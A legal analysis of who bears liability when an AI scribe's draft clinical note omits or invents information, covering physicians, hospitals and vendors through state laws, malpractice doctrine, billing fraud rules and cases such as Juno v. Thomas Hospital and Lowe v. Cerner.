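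A breach of this duty could help an injured patient prove negligence. Depending on the state, courts treat the violation of a safety law as negligence in itself or as evidence of negligence, usually only if the legislature meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The defense would point to the act's stated purpose of ensuring that patients are "properly notified" of AI use. The patient would answer that a duty to check for accuracy makes no sense unless it protects people from errors. Data Protection Report also interprets the duty as protecting people from errors. *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026) quotes one of the sponsors, a nurse practitioner, as saying that accurate documentation "ensures continuity of care".

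Texas passed a review requirement earlier, but it may not cover ordinary scribes. *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows a practitioner to use AI "for diagnostic purposes" only if the practitioner reviews all records created with AI. The act's examples of diagnostic use are recommendations on a diagnosis or a course of treatment. The requirement therefore doesn't seem to apply to software that only drafts a note from a conversation, though it may apply to a scribe that also suggests diagnoses.

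The Texas bill's standard of review also changed before it passed. An earlier version, as the Texas Legislature summarized it, required practitioners to ensure "that the data is accurate and properly managed". A House amendment instead required review consistent with the Texas Medical Board's records standards. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and up to $25,000 for each knowing or intentional one, but this money does not go to injured patients. Licensing agencies can discipline a practitioner who violates the chapter three or more times.

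Louisiana's 2026 law requires clinicians to tell patients aloud before recording a visit for AI transcription. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 649 (HB 475)* (2026) states that a professional who violates the law is immune from civil liability unless the conduct amounts to gross negligence or willful misconduct. The immunity thus applies to a failure to disclose the recording, not to a patient's claim that an omission in a signed note caused injury. The law firm AGG warns in *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters* against treating the provision as a comprehensive safe harbor.

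### The colleague who relied on the note

The colleague who prescribed the antibiotic also owed the patient reasonable care. Clinicians have to rely on each other's notes to some extent, and CMS's guidance defines a complete record partly by whether it promotes "continuity of care among providers". But a note written several days earlier cannot show what a patient has started taking since, and many experts would testify that a competent prescriber asks about current medicines before choosing a drug with well-known interactions.

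The colleague has a good defense if they asked about medications and the patient forgot to mention the warfarin, but a much weaker one if they only glanced at the chart. The patient's lawyer would probably sue both physicians, since each is likely to blame the other.

The colleague's mistake would not usually free the physician who signed. Courts generally let a later person's negligence cut off an earlier person's liability only when the later negligence was not reasonably foreseeable, and a colleague's reliance on a signed note is easy to foresee. The jury would divide the fault between them. Suppose it set the damages at $1 million and put 60% of the fault on the signer and 40% on the colleague. In some states the signer would owe $600,000 and the colleague $400,000. In others the patient could collect the full $1 million from either of them, and whoever paid could then seek contribution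 from the other.

### Does the signer bear everything?

Many commentators expect physicians to carry most of the liability when AI contributes to an injury. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that physicians "bear the biggest risk". Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, said in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that software companies typically have little exposure. In focus groups described by Medical Economics, 18 US and European surgeons generally accepted that they remained ultimately responsible even when they used AI.

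These views are about medical AI in general, but they give good reason to expect that the signer will be an obvious defendant in almost any case about an AI-drafted note. The signer owed the patient a duty, heard the conversation and had the last chance to correct the draft.

Others may also be liable. In the warfarin case, the colleague may share the fault, and the hospital would be liable for any negligence by physicians it employs. Rhode Island's scribe law places the duty to review on facilities as well as individual providers. *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* (Gerke et al., 2025) analyzes the potential liability of hospitals and manufacturers as well as clinicians.

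Recent laws on therapy show that legislators disagree about how much responsibility professionals should bear when they use AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* allows therapists to use AI for support tasks only if they keep "full responsibility" for its outputs. By contrast, the House text of the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) makes professionals responsible for clinical judgment "but not for vendor-controlled system design, algorithms, or outputs". The uses it permits include preparing therapy notes. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) confirms that the governor signed the act in June and that it contains this limit on responsibility.

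A Rhode Island therapist who is sued over a fabrication in a signed note could argue that the fabrication was a vendor-controlled output. The patient would reply that signing the note was an act of clinical judgment, and that the state's scribe law, signed the same month, required a check for accuracy. The act's wording supports both arguments, so a court would have to decide. The act offers no such defense to physicians outside mental health care.

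### How mock jurors judge physicians who use AI

The closest evidence on how a jury would treat the physician comes from experiments on other uses of AI. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended a treatment and the patient was later harmed. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged how reasonable the physician's decision was.

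Physicians who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care had a lower risk of liability than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice gave physicians no similar protection. Participants tended to see it as reasonable either to give standard care or to follow the AI. That view is more lenient than traditional malpractice law, under which a physician who follows bad advice to depart from standard care would probably be liable.

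Later experiments asked mock jurors to judge radiologists who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Jurors were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI system had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, according to AJMC. They were less likely to side with the patient if they learned the AI's error rates. In another study, they were more favorable to a radiologist who had read a CT scan first without AI and then again with it. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, suggested that people may believe AI is more accurate than it is, which would make contradicting it look worse.

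These findings may not carry over to notes. The physicians in the experiments saw a recommendation and decided whether to follow it, whereas the physician in the warfarin case never considered whether to leave out the drug, because nothing in the draft drew attention to that choice. Jurors may be more forgiving of a doctor who trusted an AI recommendation on a hard diagnosis than of one who forgot what a patient had just said.

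Error rates might also affect jurors differently when the AI drafts notes. A radiologist who overrules an AI can cite its false alarms to explain why. But if jurors learn that about one draft in 20 contains a potentially serious error, as in the UC Davis pilot, they may conclude that the physician had good reason to check. The result on double reading is more encouraging for careful physicians, because it suggests that jurors might respect one who wrote down the key facts before opening the draft, although nobody appears to have tested this.

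Even for radiology, mock jurors are an imperfect guide to verdicts. Real jurors hear from opposing experts and deliberate together, and most malpractice cases settle before trial.

### Bills that rest on a signed note

A signed note can also create liability when no patient is hurt. Clinics bill Medicare and other insurers based on their notes, and Tran reminds physicians that they remain responsible for ensuring that a note supports medical necessity, meaning that the patient needed the service. According to TMLT's sample notice to patients, scribe data can help staff choose diagnosis codes for billing. If a clinician signs a draft that includes a diagnosis nobody discussed, the clinic may charge for more than it did.

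The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or causes someone else to submit one. It also covers false records that are material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not ordinary carelessness. The government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. A defendant who loses owes up to three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, and a whistleblower who brings the case can receive a share.

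Different errors matter for billing than for malpractice. Omitting the warfarin would not inflate a bill, but an invented diagnosis or treatment decision could. Since 2021, the billing level for an office visit has depended on the complexity of the medical decisions or the time spent, so a fabricated physical examination is less likely than before to raise the price. A higher bill may be legitimate if a longer AI-drafted note records work that the physician did but used to leave out.

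The government has pursued large cases over diagnoses that it believed the visits did not support. In January 2026, affiliates of the health system Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations that they had pressed physicians to add diagnoses to patients' records after visits in order to increase Medicare payments. The case was not about AI scribes. The organizations, not the individual physicians, paid the settlement, which did not establish liability.

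A single invented diagnosis that a physician misses is most likely an honest mistake. The clinic must still return the overpayment once it identifies the error, and knowingly keeping the money can itself violate the act. A physician who signs hundreds of drafts unread is at greater legal risk, particularly after warnings that the scribe adds diagnoses, because a prosecutor could call that reckless disregard. The government could use the physician's whole pattern of signing as evidence, whereas a patient suing for malpractice has to connect one careless signature to one injury.

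## The hospital or practice: liability for staff and for choosing the tool

The patient in the warfarin case can sue the hospital that owns the practice both for the physician's negligence and for the hospital's own negligence, such as buying an unreliable AI scribe or leaving physicians no time to review drafts. The two claims rest on different evidence, and the second can succeed even if the jury clears the physician.

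### Liability through the clinician

A hospital is vicariously liable for negligence its employees commit within the scope of their work, and signing notes is part of a physician's job. A patient suing a hospital that employs the physician therefore has to prove only that the physician was negligent and that the negligence harmed her. The same would probably be true if the physician had used a scribe app the hospital never approved, because writing notes is still part of the job.

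If the hospital also employs the colleague who prescribed the antibiotic, it is liable for both physicians. In the earlier $1 million example, it would owe the full amount no matter how the jury divided the fault, so it gains nothing if one physician persuades the jury to blame the other.

Many physicians who work in hospitals are independent contractors, and a hospital is not normally liable for a contractor's negligence. The main exception is apparent authority, which applies when a hospital leads patients to believe that a physician acts on its behalf. The Minnesota Supreme Court, for example, requires that the hospital held the physician out as its agent or knowingly let the physician act as one, and that the patient relied on this. Courts have disagreed about whether the patient must also show that they would have refused care from a contractor, but the trend is against requiring it.

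The woman on warfarin would have a good argument if the hospital's name was on the practice's door, its bills and its patient portal. Her argument would be weaker in some states if she had signed a form saying that the physicians were independent contractors.

Neither rule makes the hospital liable for the AI scribe as if the software were a careless employee. Vicarious liability requires negligence by a person or a company, and software is neither. The vendor can be negligent, but it is usually an independent contractor too. The vicarious claim therefore fails if the jury decides that both physicians took reasonable care. That could happen, since the defense can argue that a careful physician might easily miss an omission. The patient would then need to show that the hospital itself was careless.

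### The hospital's own negligence

Courts have long held hospitals responsible for their own negligence as well as their employees' mistakes. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost his leg after a cast cut off his circulation. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital and let the jury consider accreditation standards, state regulations and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of what it should have done. Many states now recognize such claims. New Mexico's model jury instruction, in NMOneSource's *Duty of hospital; patient care*, defines the duty as ordinary care to prevent foreseeable and unreasonable risks, and requires more care as the danger increases.

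A hospital has a duty to check a physician's competence before letting them treat patients, and again periodically, typically every two years. A patient's lawyer might argue that a hospital "hires" an AI scribe and should check its track record in the same way. Some judges may find the comparison strained, but the lawyer can argue without it that the hospital was careless in buying or running the software.

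Courts are much more reluctant to require hospitals to supervise individual treatment decisions as they happen. The patient would therefore do better to argue that the hospital had no adequate system for catching errors than that an administrator should have caught the particular error.

Her lawyer would look at several of the hospital's decisions, starting with the purchase. Anderson and colleagues found that scribes differ widely in accuracy, so a hospital that bought on price alone took a real risk. A careful hospital would run its own trial, since published comparisons may not show which vendor's product did best.

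Configuration and training affect how easily a physician can find an error. The hospital may be able to choose whether the review screen displays the transcript beside the draft, and it decides whether to warn physicians that omissions are the most common error. Training could also cover unclear statements by patients. Healthcare Dive reported that an AI scribe picks one meaning for such a statement without alerting the clinician, whereas a human note-taker would be more likely to ask.

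Jurors may find workload the easiest part of the case to understand. A physician who sees 20 patients a day and spends just under two minutes reading each draft needs about 37 minutes a day for reading alone. If the hospital filled that time with extra appointments, it made careful review unlikely. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* lists lack of time, lack of training and automation bias among the reasons clinicians struggle to act as fact-checkers.

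The hospital also has to keep monitoring the tool after launch. Jennifer Geetter, a health lawyer, told Healthcare Dive that a scribe's accuracy can degrade over time "like a knife that gets dull". Only the institution and the vendor can see patterns across thousands of notes. A physician who corrects a missing drug can't know that 30 colleagues corrected the same kind of error that week.

### *Parker* and the duty to test a product

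The law is unsettled on whether a hospital has a duty to investigate the products it buys. Judge Harris Hartz considered the question for the New Mexico Court of Appeals in *Parker v. St. Vincent Hosp.* (1996). Denise Parker claimed that the Teflon in her artificial jaw joints wore away and damaged the bone. The manufacturer was bankrupt, and she sued the hospital, which had ordered the joints at the request of the surgeon who implanted them and billed for them at a markup.

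The court refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for the device's design. Other courts had reached the same result because hospitals provide services and do not distribute products, but Hartz called such distinctions artificial and relied on policy instead. A hospital that does not alter a device cannot have designed it negligently. The surgeon had chosen the device, so the patient had not relied on the hospital's expertise in selecting it. A hospital with few cases might also judge a device less accurately than the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does, and turning each hospital into a "mini-FDA" would raise costs.

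The court did not reject the claim that the hospital had negligently failed to investigate the joints, but it did not decide whether the hospital had a duty to do so. It sent the case back for more evidence. Hartz asked whether a hospital should do its own research, review the medical literature or monitor the patients who received the implants. Hartz thought a duty that cost a lot and added little safety would be unwise. But if federal law already required hospitals to investigate, there might be little reason to exempt them from liability for doing it carelessly.

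The case for a duty is stronger with AI scribes than with jaw joints. The hospital usually chooses the scribe, so physicians and patients do rely on its judgment. Its testing would rarely duplicate the FDA's work, because current AI transcription tools are not regulated devices. Gerke et al. conclude that responsibility for the tools' safety falls to others. A health system also has far more data on a scribe than it would have on a rare implant.

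The best argument against the duty is the work it requires. Comparing a note with a recording takes time, and a vendor may update the software soon after the hospital has finished testing it. A large health system can afford regular checks, but a court might expect much less of a practice with two physicians. *Parker* is also a decision of one state's intermediate appeals court, so courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

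### *Juno v. Thomas Hospital*

The $140 million insulin verdict in Alabama shows how a jury can react when a hospital relies on a documentation service it has not checked. Sharron Juno, a 59-year-old woman with diabetes, left Thomas Hospital in March 2008 after treatment for a clogged dialysis port. She soon developed complications, and her physician arranged for her to enter a rehabilitation facility.

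According to Rubin, Russell and Cohn in *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal*, the physician dictated a discharge summary that included 8 units of Levemir, a long-acting insulin. The hospital's US transcription company, Precyse, had passed the work to two firms in India, Medusind and Sam Tech. The transcript came back with 80 units.

A hospital nurse then prepared the admission order for the rehabilitation facility. The records department was scanning the original forms, so the nurse copied the dose from the unsigned transcript onto an order form that already had the physician's signature. Staff at the facility followed what looked like a valid order. Juno went into cardiac arrest, never regained consciousness and died eight days later.

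*Legal Perils of Problematic Transcription* (Birmingham Medical News, 2013) reports that the physician had no chance to review the transcript before the wrong dose left the hospital. The transcription companies were supposed to have supervisors in Mumbai check the work, but the family's lawyer, Skip Finkbohner, told Business Alabama in *Top Dollar Jury Awards* that nobody followed those procedures. *When the Stakes Are High* (2023), a training presentation by the malpractice insurer ProAssurance, says that no clinician questioned the dose either.

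Juno's estate sued the hospital and the three companies for negligence. It argued that they had transcribed the dictation carelessly, failed to catch the error, and failed to hire, train and supervise the transcriptionist properly. It also accused the hospital's staff of breaking the hospital's own procedures and national safety standards by preparing an order from a transcript that no physician had reviewed or signed.

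The evidence about the hospital's choice of service was damaging. The hospital had saved about two cents per line by outsourcing, and its staff did not know that the work went abroad. Officials from the US company testified that the Indian firms met US accuracy standards, but officials from those firms testified that the firms did not. Six former Precyse employees described poor transcripts, and Finkbohner said the company had fired one experienced transcriptionist after she complained about quality.

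In December 2012 the jury found all the defendants negligent and awarded $140 million, twice what Finkbohner had suggested. AP reported that the hospital called the verdict excessive and planned to appeal. Instead, the hospital, Precyse and Medusind settled confidentially, and Sam Tech did not contest the verdict, according to Business Alabama. Rubin and colleagues mention a report that one of the Indian firms had settled just before the verdict, but Finkbohner said he released no defendant from the case until the end. The amount the family received is not public, and no appeals court appears to have ruled on the case.

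### What *Juno* means for AI scribes

Much of the case against Thomas Hospital would also apply to a hospital that deployed an AI scribe carelessly. A patient's lawyer could ask what the hospital saved, whether it tested the vendor's accuracy claims, and what it did when staff complained. The lawyer could also hold the hospital to its own policies. If a policy requires physicians to verify every draft, but the hospital knows from its software logs that many sign within seconds, the policy resembles the quality check in Mumbai that nobody performed.

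Juno's physician had signed a form but never saw the transcript, so there was little reason to blame the physician for the dose. A physician who uses an AI scribe sees the draft before signing it. The hospital can therefore argue, as Thomas Hospital could not, that it had a review step and the physician did it badly. This argument could shift much of the liability to the physician if the physician is an independent contractor. It helps far less if the physician is an employee, because the hospital has to pay for an employee's negligence.

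The rehabilitation staff gave 80 units because the order appeared to have a physician's approval. A nominal sign-off on an AI draft can mislead the next clinician in a similar way, because that clinician cannot tell whether the signer read the draft.

The errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. A nurse or pharmacist could have noticed that 80 units was a large dose, and Rubin and colleagues suggest that a quick look at a drug reference might have prompted a call to the physician. The warfarin note would prompt no such call, because a missing drug leaves no odd number to question. The claim about hiring and training a transcriptionist also has no direct equivalent for software. The patient would instead challenge the hospital's choice of product or bring a separate claim against the vendor over a defect.

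The size of the *Juno* verdict is a poor guide to the damages in a scribe case. Alabama allows only punitive damages for wrongful death, so the jury chose an amount to punish, not to compensate the family for its losses. A jury verdict also sets no precedent for later cases, though hospitals can learn from this one what evidence angers jurors.

### What accreditors and the federal government expect

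A patient's lawyer would also look for published standards that the hospital failed to meet. The most relevant is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance that the Joint Commission issued in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals, and the guidance covers clinical documentation tools. It recommends that before buying a tool, hospitals ask how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample that resembles their own patients. It also recommends that after buying a tool, hospitals train users, monitor performance, and report errors to their leadership and the vendor.

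The guidance is less clear on how often to check an AI scribe. It says hospitals should check tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often, while tools that simply help with documentation "can be checked periodically". A hospital that audited its scribe once a year could cite that line in its defense. The patient would answer that the same passage tells hospitals to consider how close a tool is to care decisions and what could go wrong. The patient's reading is better for an AI scribe, because a scribe that writes the medication history is very close to the next prescribing decision, but the wording gives a hospital room to disagree.

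The guidance is voluntary, although National Law Review expects it to influence future accreditation. In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification program for hospitals and health systems. The program assesses how they govern and monitor AI but does not certify individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A New Jersey system became the first to earn the certification that summer (Hughes, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*, 2026).

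Certification would help a hospital show a jury that it took AI safety seriously, but it would not prove that the hospital's scribe was accurate. A certified hospital that skipped its planned audits might also look worse than a hospital that never promised audits.

Other groups have made it harder for a hospital to argue that it did not know what to do. The AMA has published a toolkit for health systems that covers vendor evaluation and oversight, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, opened its error-reporting network to AI problems in August 2026, as Mariah Taylor reported in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (2026). But no established standards exist for audit trails showing how a scribe produced a note, according to *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*.

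Medicare's federal conditions for hospitals are broader and older. Besides accurate records, they require a program that tracks medical errors, analyzes their causes and takes preventive action. They also make the hospital's governing body responsible for services provided under contract. These rules long predate AI scribes and don't specify how to test one. But a patient could argue that they impose the kind of federal duty that Hartz had in mind in *Parker*. The hospital would reply that a general duty to track errors is not a duty to compare AI drafts with recordings.

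The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a federal research agency, announced a Super Intelligence for Healthcare Improvement Initiative in October 2026, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*. "Super Intelligence" is the current administration's name for AI. The agency does not regulate hospitals, so the initiative is unlikely to create a new legal duty that patients could sue over.

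### The warfarin case with and without audits

Suppose a hospital never audited its AI scribe and scheduled visits back to back, so physicians signed their notes in the few seconds between patients. If the hospital employs the physician, the vicarious claim is simpler, and the schedule does not excuse the careless signature. The direct claim gives the patient a second chance if the jury sympathizes with the overworked physician. It also matters if the physician is a contractor, who would have good reason to tell the jury about the schedule.

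Causation is harder to prove in the direct claim. The patient has to show that a careful hospital would have audited its notes, that the audit would have revealed missing drugs, and that the hospital's response would have led this physician to record the warfarin. Suppose the scribe leaves a newly mentioned drug out of one draft in 100. An audit of 50 random notes would have about a 40% chance of including at least one such error. An audit of 300 would have a 95% chance, but listening to 300 fifteen-minute visits takes 75 hours. The hospital could argue that a reasonable audit might well have found nothing.

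Lack of time is easier to connect to the injury. The patient could argue that with a few more minutes, and training on omissions, the physician would have gone back over what the patient said about her medicines. This is a better argument than saying only that the physician would have read the draft, since reading alone might not have revealed the omission.

The patient's case is strongest if the hospital did audit its notes, found that the scribe was leaving out drugs, and told nobody. She no longer has to prove what an audit would have revealed, and the hospital could have warned physicians at almost no cost. Some jurors might see the hospital's silence as worse than the physician's mistake, and in many states consciously disregarding a known danger can justify punitive damages.

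Suppose the hospital tested several scribes, audited its notes against recordings, warned physicians that drafts could omit drugs, and gave them time to check. A claim that the hospital itself was negligent would probably fail. But if an employed physician still signed a note within seconds and the jury found that negligent, the hospital would owe the same compensation as it would without these precautions.

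## The vendor: negligence and product liability for software

The patient in the warfarin case can sue the company that made the AI scribe even though she has no contract with it. For a negligence claim, she must prove that the vendor was careless in designing, testing or supporting the software, and that this helped cause her bleeding. She would not have to prove carelessness under strict liability, but that applies only if the court treats the scribe as a product.

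Her lawyer has a practical reason to sue the vendor too. Many states cap damages in malpractice cases, but those caps generally protect health care providers, not software companies.

### Product or service?

Courts have traditionally been reluctant to apply strict liability to software. Jamie Lanphear, a Reed Smith lawyer who writes for product liability defense lawyers, gives the usual reasons: software is intangible, companies often license it or give it away instead of selling it, and its failures look more like bad service than manufacturing defects. According to Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023), most US decisions up to then suggested that computerized information is not a product, as did the American Law Institute's second and third restatements of tort law.

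An AI scribe could be treated as a service or a product. It produces a new document for each visit, as a typing service would. The transcription companies in *Juno* did that kind of work, and the family sued them for negligence. But nobody at the vendor writes the note. The vendor supplies the same software to many clinicians who have no way to inspect it, which is a common reason for holding manufacturers strictly liable.

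Lanphear finds three approaches in recent decisions. Some courts ask whether each feature a plaintiff complains about has a physical equivalent, as a federal court in California did in 2023 with the parental controls on social media platforms. Others look at the app as a whole. In a 2024 Florida case, the court received a recommendation to treat the dating app Grindr as a product because the company had designed, mass-marketed and profited from it, but the parties ended the case before the court adopted the recommendation. The third approach separates the design of an app from the words and ideas it delivers.

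That distinction was decisive in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to its AI chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that its app was a service. The court ruled that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages and giving them no way to exclude indecent content. The court accepted that the conversations may have harmed the boy, but reasoned that the alleged defects had made those conversations possible.

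A lawyer for the woman on warfarin could use the same reasoning. If she complains only that the medication list was wrong, the vendor will say that she is suing over words. Her stronger argument is that the software let a physician sign without any check for missing drugs, because that is a feature of the app. The older cases on words and ideas are also quite different from hers. One concerned a video game that allegedly inspired a player to stab someone. A court might be more willing to impose strict liability for a medication list than for a story.

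*Garcia* is a limited precedent, however. It is a trial court's ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the court assumed the mother's allegations were true and decided only whether they could support a claim. In July 2025, the court refused to certify the ruling for an early appeal, National Law Review reported. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed the ruling, according to *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026).

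Similar suits have followed. A February 2026 filing in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026) lists at least five coordinated actions against OpenAI, though that title doesn't establish that ChatGPT is a product. In another chatbot case, Google argued that "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe a general "switch in mindset from service to product", but no appeals court appears to have decided whether AI software is a product.

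The patient could lose this argument and still sue for negligence. In Virginia she would have to, because the state does not allow strict product liability. That may be why nobody in *Lowe v. Cerner* seems to have questioned whether the software was a product, as Boranian (2022) noted in a blog post.

### *Lowe v. Cerner*

*Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit in 2022, is probably the most useful precedent for a suit against a scribe vendor, although the software involved was an electronic form for medical orders. The court presented the facts in the light most favorable to the plaintiff.

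In April 2016, Alexandra Booth, a surgeon at Virginia Hospital Center, removed the gallbladder of Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old man. Taylor had sleep apnea, so Booth wanted a monitor to track his blood oxygen continuously and sound an alarm if it dropped. She entered the order at 4:34 p.m. in software made by Cerner, choosing "daily" for the frequency and "once" for the recurrence.

The hospital had configured the system so that "once" set a start time of 10 a.m., based on when its pharmacy filled medication orders. The order screen still showed 4:34 p.m. that day, and the hospital could not change this display because Cerner had hardcoded it.

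The 10 a.m. start time did appear on a second screen, which listed the orders Booth had yet to sign. But the oxygen order was the last of 30, and the list showed details for only the first few. Booth could approve them all without scrolling down, and she did. At about 10:30 the next morning she found Taylor unresponsive. He had gone into respiratory arrest and suffered brain damage.

Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, sued the hospital and Booth's employer for malpractice and settled with them. She also sued Cerner for $50 million, alleging two design defects and a failure to warn users. The alleged defects were that the order screen displayed the wrong start time and that the second screen let physicians approve orders without seeing the details.

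The district court granted summary judgment to Cerner, ending the case without a trial because it thought no reasonable jury could find for Lowe. Her experts had relied on usability standards that were not part of the federal certification program for health software, which Cerner's product had passed. The court also said that most of the alleged defects came from the hospital's choices and that Cerner had received no similar complaints. It faulted the experts for not ruling out the hospital, Booth or the nurses as the cause of the injury.

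The appeals court disagreed 2 to 1 and sent both claims back for trial. In Virginia, a plaintiff can use government standards, industry standards or consumers' reasonable expectations to show that a design is unsafe. Cerner's federal certification was relevant only to government standards. One of Lowe's experts used a protocol from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to argue that the order screen gave "Inadequate Feedback About Automation". The other cited an industry standard called "forgiveness", under which software should help users avoid errors and recover from them. The hospital had chosen the 10 a.m. default, but Cerner had built the misleading display and the option to approve orders without seeing them.

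Booth's mistake did not end the case, because an injury can have several legal causes under Virginia law, and everyone whose negligence contributed is liable. Lowe had to show only that Cerner's negligence was one necessary cause. Cerner could escape liability by blaming someone else only if it proved that the other person's negligence had entirely replaced its own, so that its own did not contribute "in the slightest degree" to the injury. A later mistake does not replace earlier negligence that set it in motion. Booth testified that she had relied on the time shown on the first screen, so a jury could find that Cerner's design had led to her error.

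Judge Wilkinson dissented, writing that Cerner was a defendant only because it had a "deep pocket". Staff had used the software for six years without mishap, and the second screen had shown the actual start time. The nurses had missed a check of Taylor's vital signs and failed to act on the anesthesiologist's separate request for the same monitoring. Wilkinson would have upheld the ruling for Cerner, or at least let the district court reconsider it under the correct rule on causation and decide whether the experts' testimony was admissible. He also warned that companies may settle weak cases to avoid a jury sympathetic to the plaintiff, and that such suits could deter products that improve care.

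The opinion is unpublished, so it is not binding precedent even in the Fourth Circuit. The court ruled only that a jury could find Cerner liable. No later verdict or ruling on the merits appears to be public.

A scribe vendor would point out that Booth entered an order and was misled by the screen, while the physician in the warfarin case signed a note within seconds. That makes it easier to blame the physician. But under the rule in *Lowe*, the patient would need to prove only that the scribe's design was one cause of her injury.

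### Design defect

A design defect is a flaw in the plan of a product, so every copy has it. According to Lanphear, the test in many states is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Another common test is whether the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Plaintiffs often have to show that a safer design was practical, and doing so helps even where the law does not require it.

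In the warfarin case, the patient's lawyer would claim that the scribe recorded her remark, left it out of the draft, and gave the physician no sign that anything was missing. The lawyer would then need to identify a design that would have prevented this injury.

One proposal is to link each sentence in the draft to the passage of the transcript that supports it. This would help with fabrications, because a physician who clicked on a sentence about Prozac would find that nobody had discussed the drug. But it would not have helped with the warfarin draft, which had no sentence about warfarin to click on. Nor would it help with other omissions, the most common kind of error in AI drafts.

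The lawyer could also propose that the software flag uncertain passages. A flag might have helped if the patient had mumbled the drug's name and the speech-recognition software had transcribed it with low confidence. If the software had transcribed "warfarin" with high confidence and the language model had then left it out, a flag based on transcription confidence would not have appeared.

A better proposal for this case is a program that lists every drug named in the transcript and compares the list with the draft. If warfarin were in the transcript but not the draft, the program would ask the physician to add the drug or dismiss the prompt before signing. Healthcare Dive's *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (2026) already lists prompts to confirm medications, dosages and allergies among the precautions hospitals can take. A general question about whether the medications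 are correct might not have helped, because a physician in a hurry can click "yes", but a prompt that named warfarin would have had a better chance of helping.

To prove causation, the patient has to show that the safer design would have worked for the physician who signed her note. Links to the transcript would have done little to help a physician who didn't read the draft.

The vendor would object that such a check causes false alarms. Patients mention drugs they stopped taking years ago, drugs their relatives take and drugs they saw advertised on television. If nine prompts in ten are pointless, physicians may start to dismiss the tenth. The vendor could limit the check to especially dangerous drugs, such as blood thinners and insulin, but the check would then miss other drugs.

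The patient's expert should therefore test the proposal on recorded visits, counting the missing drugs it catches and the times it interrupts for no reason. In *Lowe*, the court contrasted the plaintiff's experts with one in an earlier case who had said that a ladder needed extra bracing without testing whether it met published standards. Evidence that a competing scribe already had such a check would also help the patient's case. Booth's testimony that another hospital's software had not caused the same problem supported Lowe's case.

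The standard about feedback on automation would also help the patient, but it applies less directly to an AI scribe. Cerner's system changed a start time according to a fixed rule, and the first screen could have displayed the result. A language model that leaves out a drug does not normally produce a record of the omission. The vendor would have to build a separate check to find the omission, and the patient would have to persuade the jury that a reasonable company would have built one.

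### Manufacturing defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as broken glass in one bottle out of a batch. The maker is strictly liable for such a defect, even if it took every reasonable precaution. This claim is attractive to a patient, who would not need to propose a better design.

She could argue that the vendor intended its notes to include current medications and that hers left out the warfarin. An AI scribe can produce different notes from the same visit, so another run might have included it. On this view, her draft is defective in the same way as the bottle with glass in it.

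The vendor would answer that the software worked as designed, and that variation between drafts is part of the design. It could add that a draft consists of words, which the court in *Garcia* did not treat as a product. The vendor would probably win. The patient's theory would make vendors strictly liable for almost any harmful mistake in a draft, and judges already cautious about software are unlikely to go that far.

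The claim is more promising if part of the system malfunctioned, for example if a faulty update cut off every transcript after ten minutes or a failed upload lost part of the audio. The scribe recorded the remark about warfarin, so her lawyer would want to know whether it reached the transcript. If it did, the omission probably came from the language model and belongs in a design claim.

### Failure to warn

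A vendor can also be liable for failing to warn users about a danger it knew or should have known about, though it usually has no duty to warn of an obvious danger. In the warfarin case, the patient would argue that the vendor knew its drafts could omit newly mentioned drugs but told physicians only to review them for accuracy.

A draft note can look complete and still lack an important drug. The vendor would call that danger obvious, since everyone knows that software makes mistakes. That is a fair answer to a complaint about errors in general, but it is less convincing for this specific risk. A useful warning would tell physicians to recall the medicines discussed in the visit before they read the draft's list.

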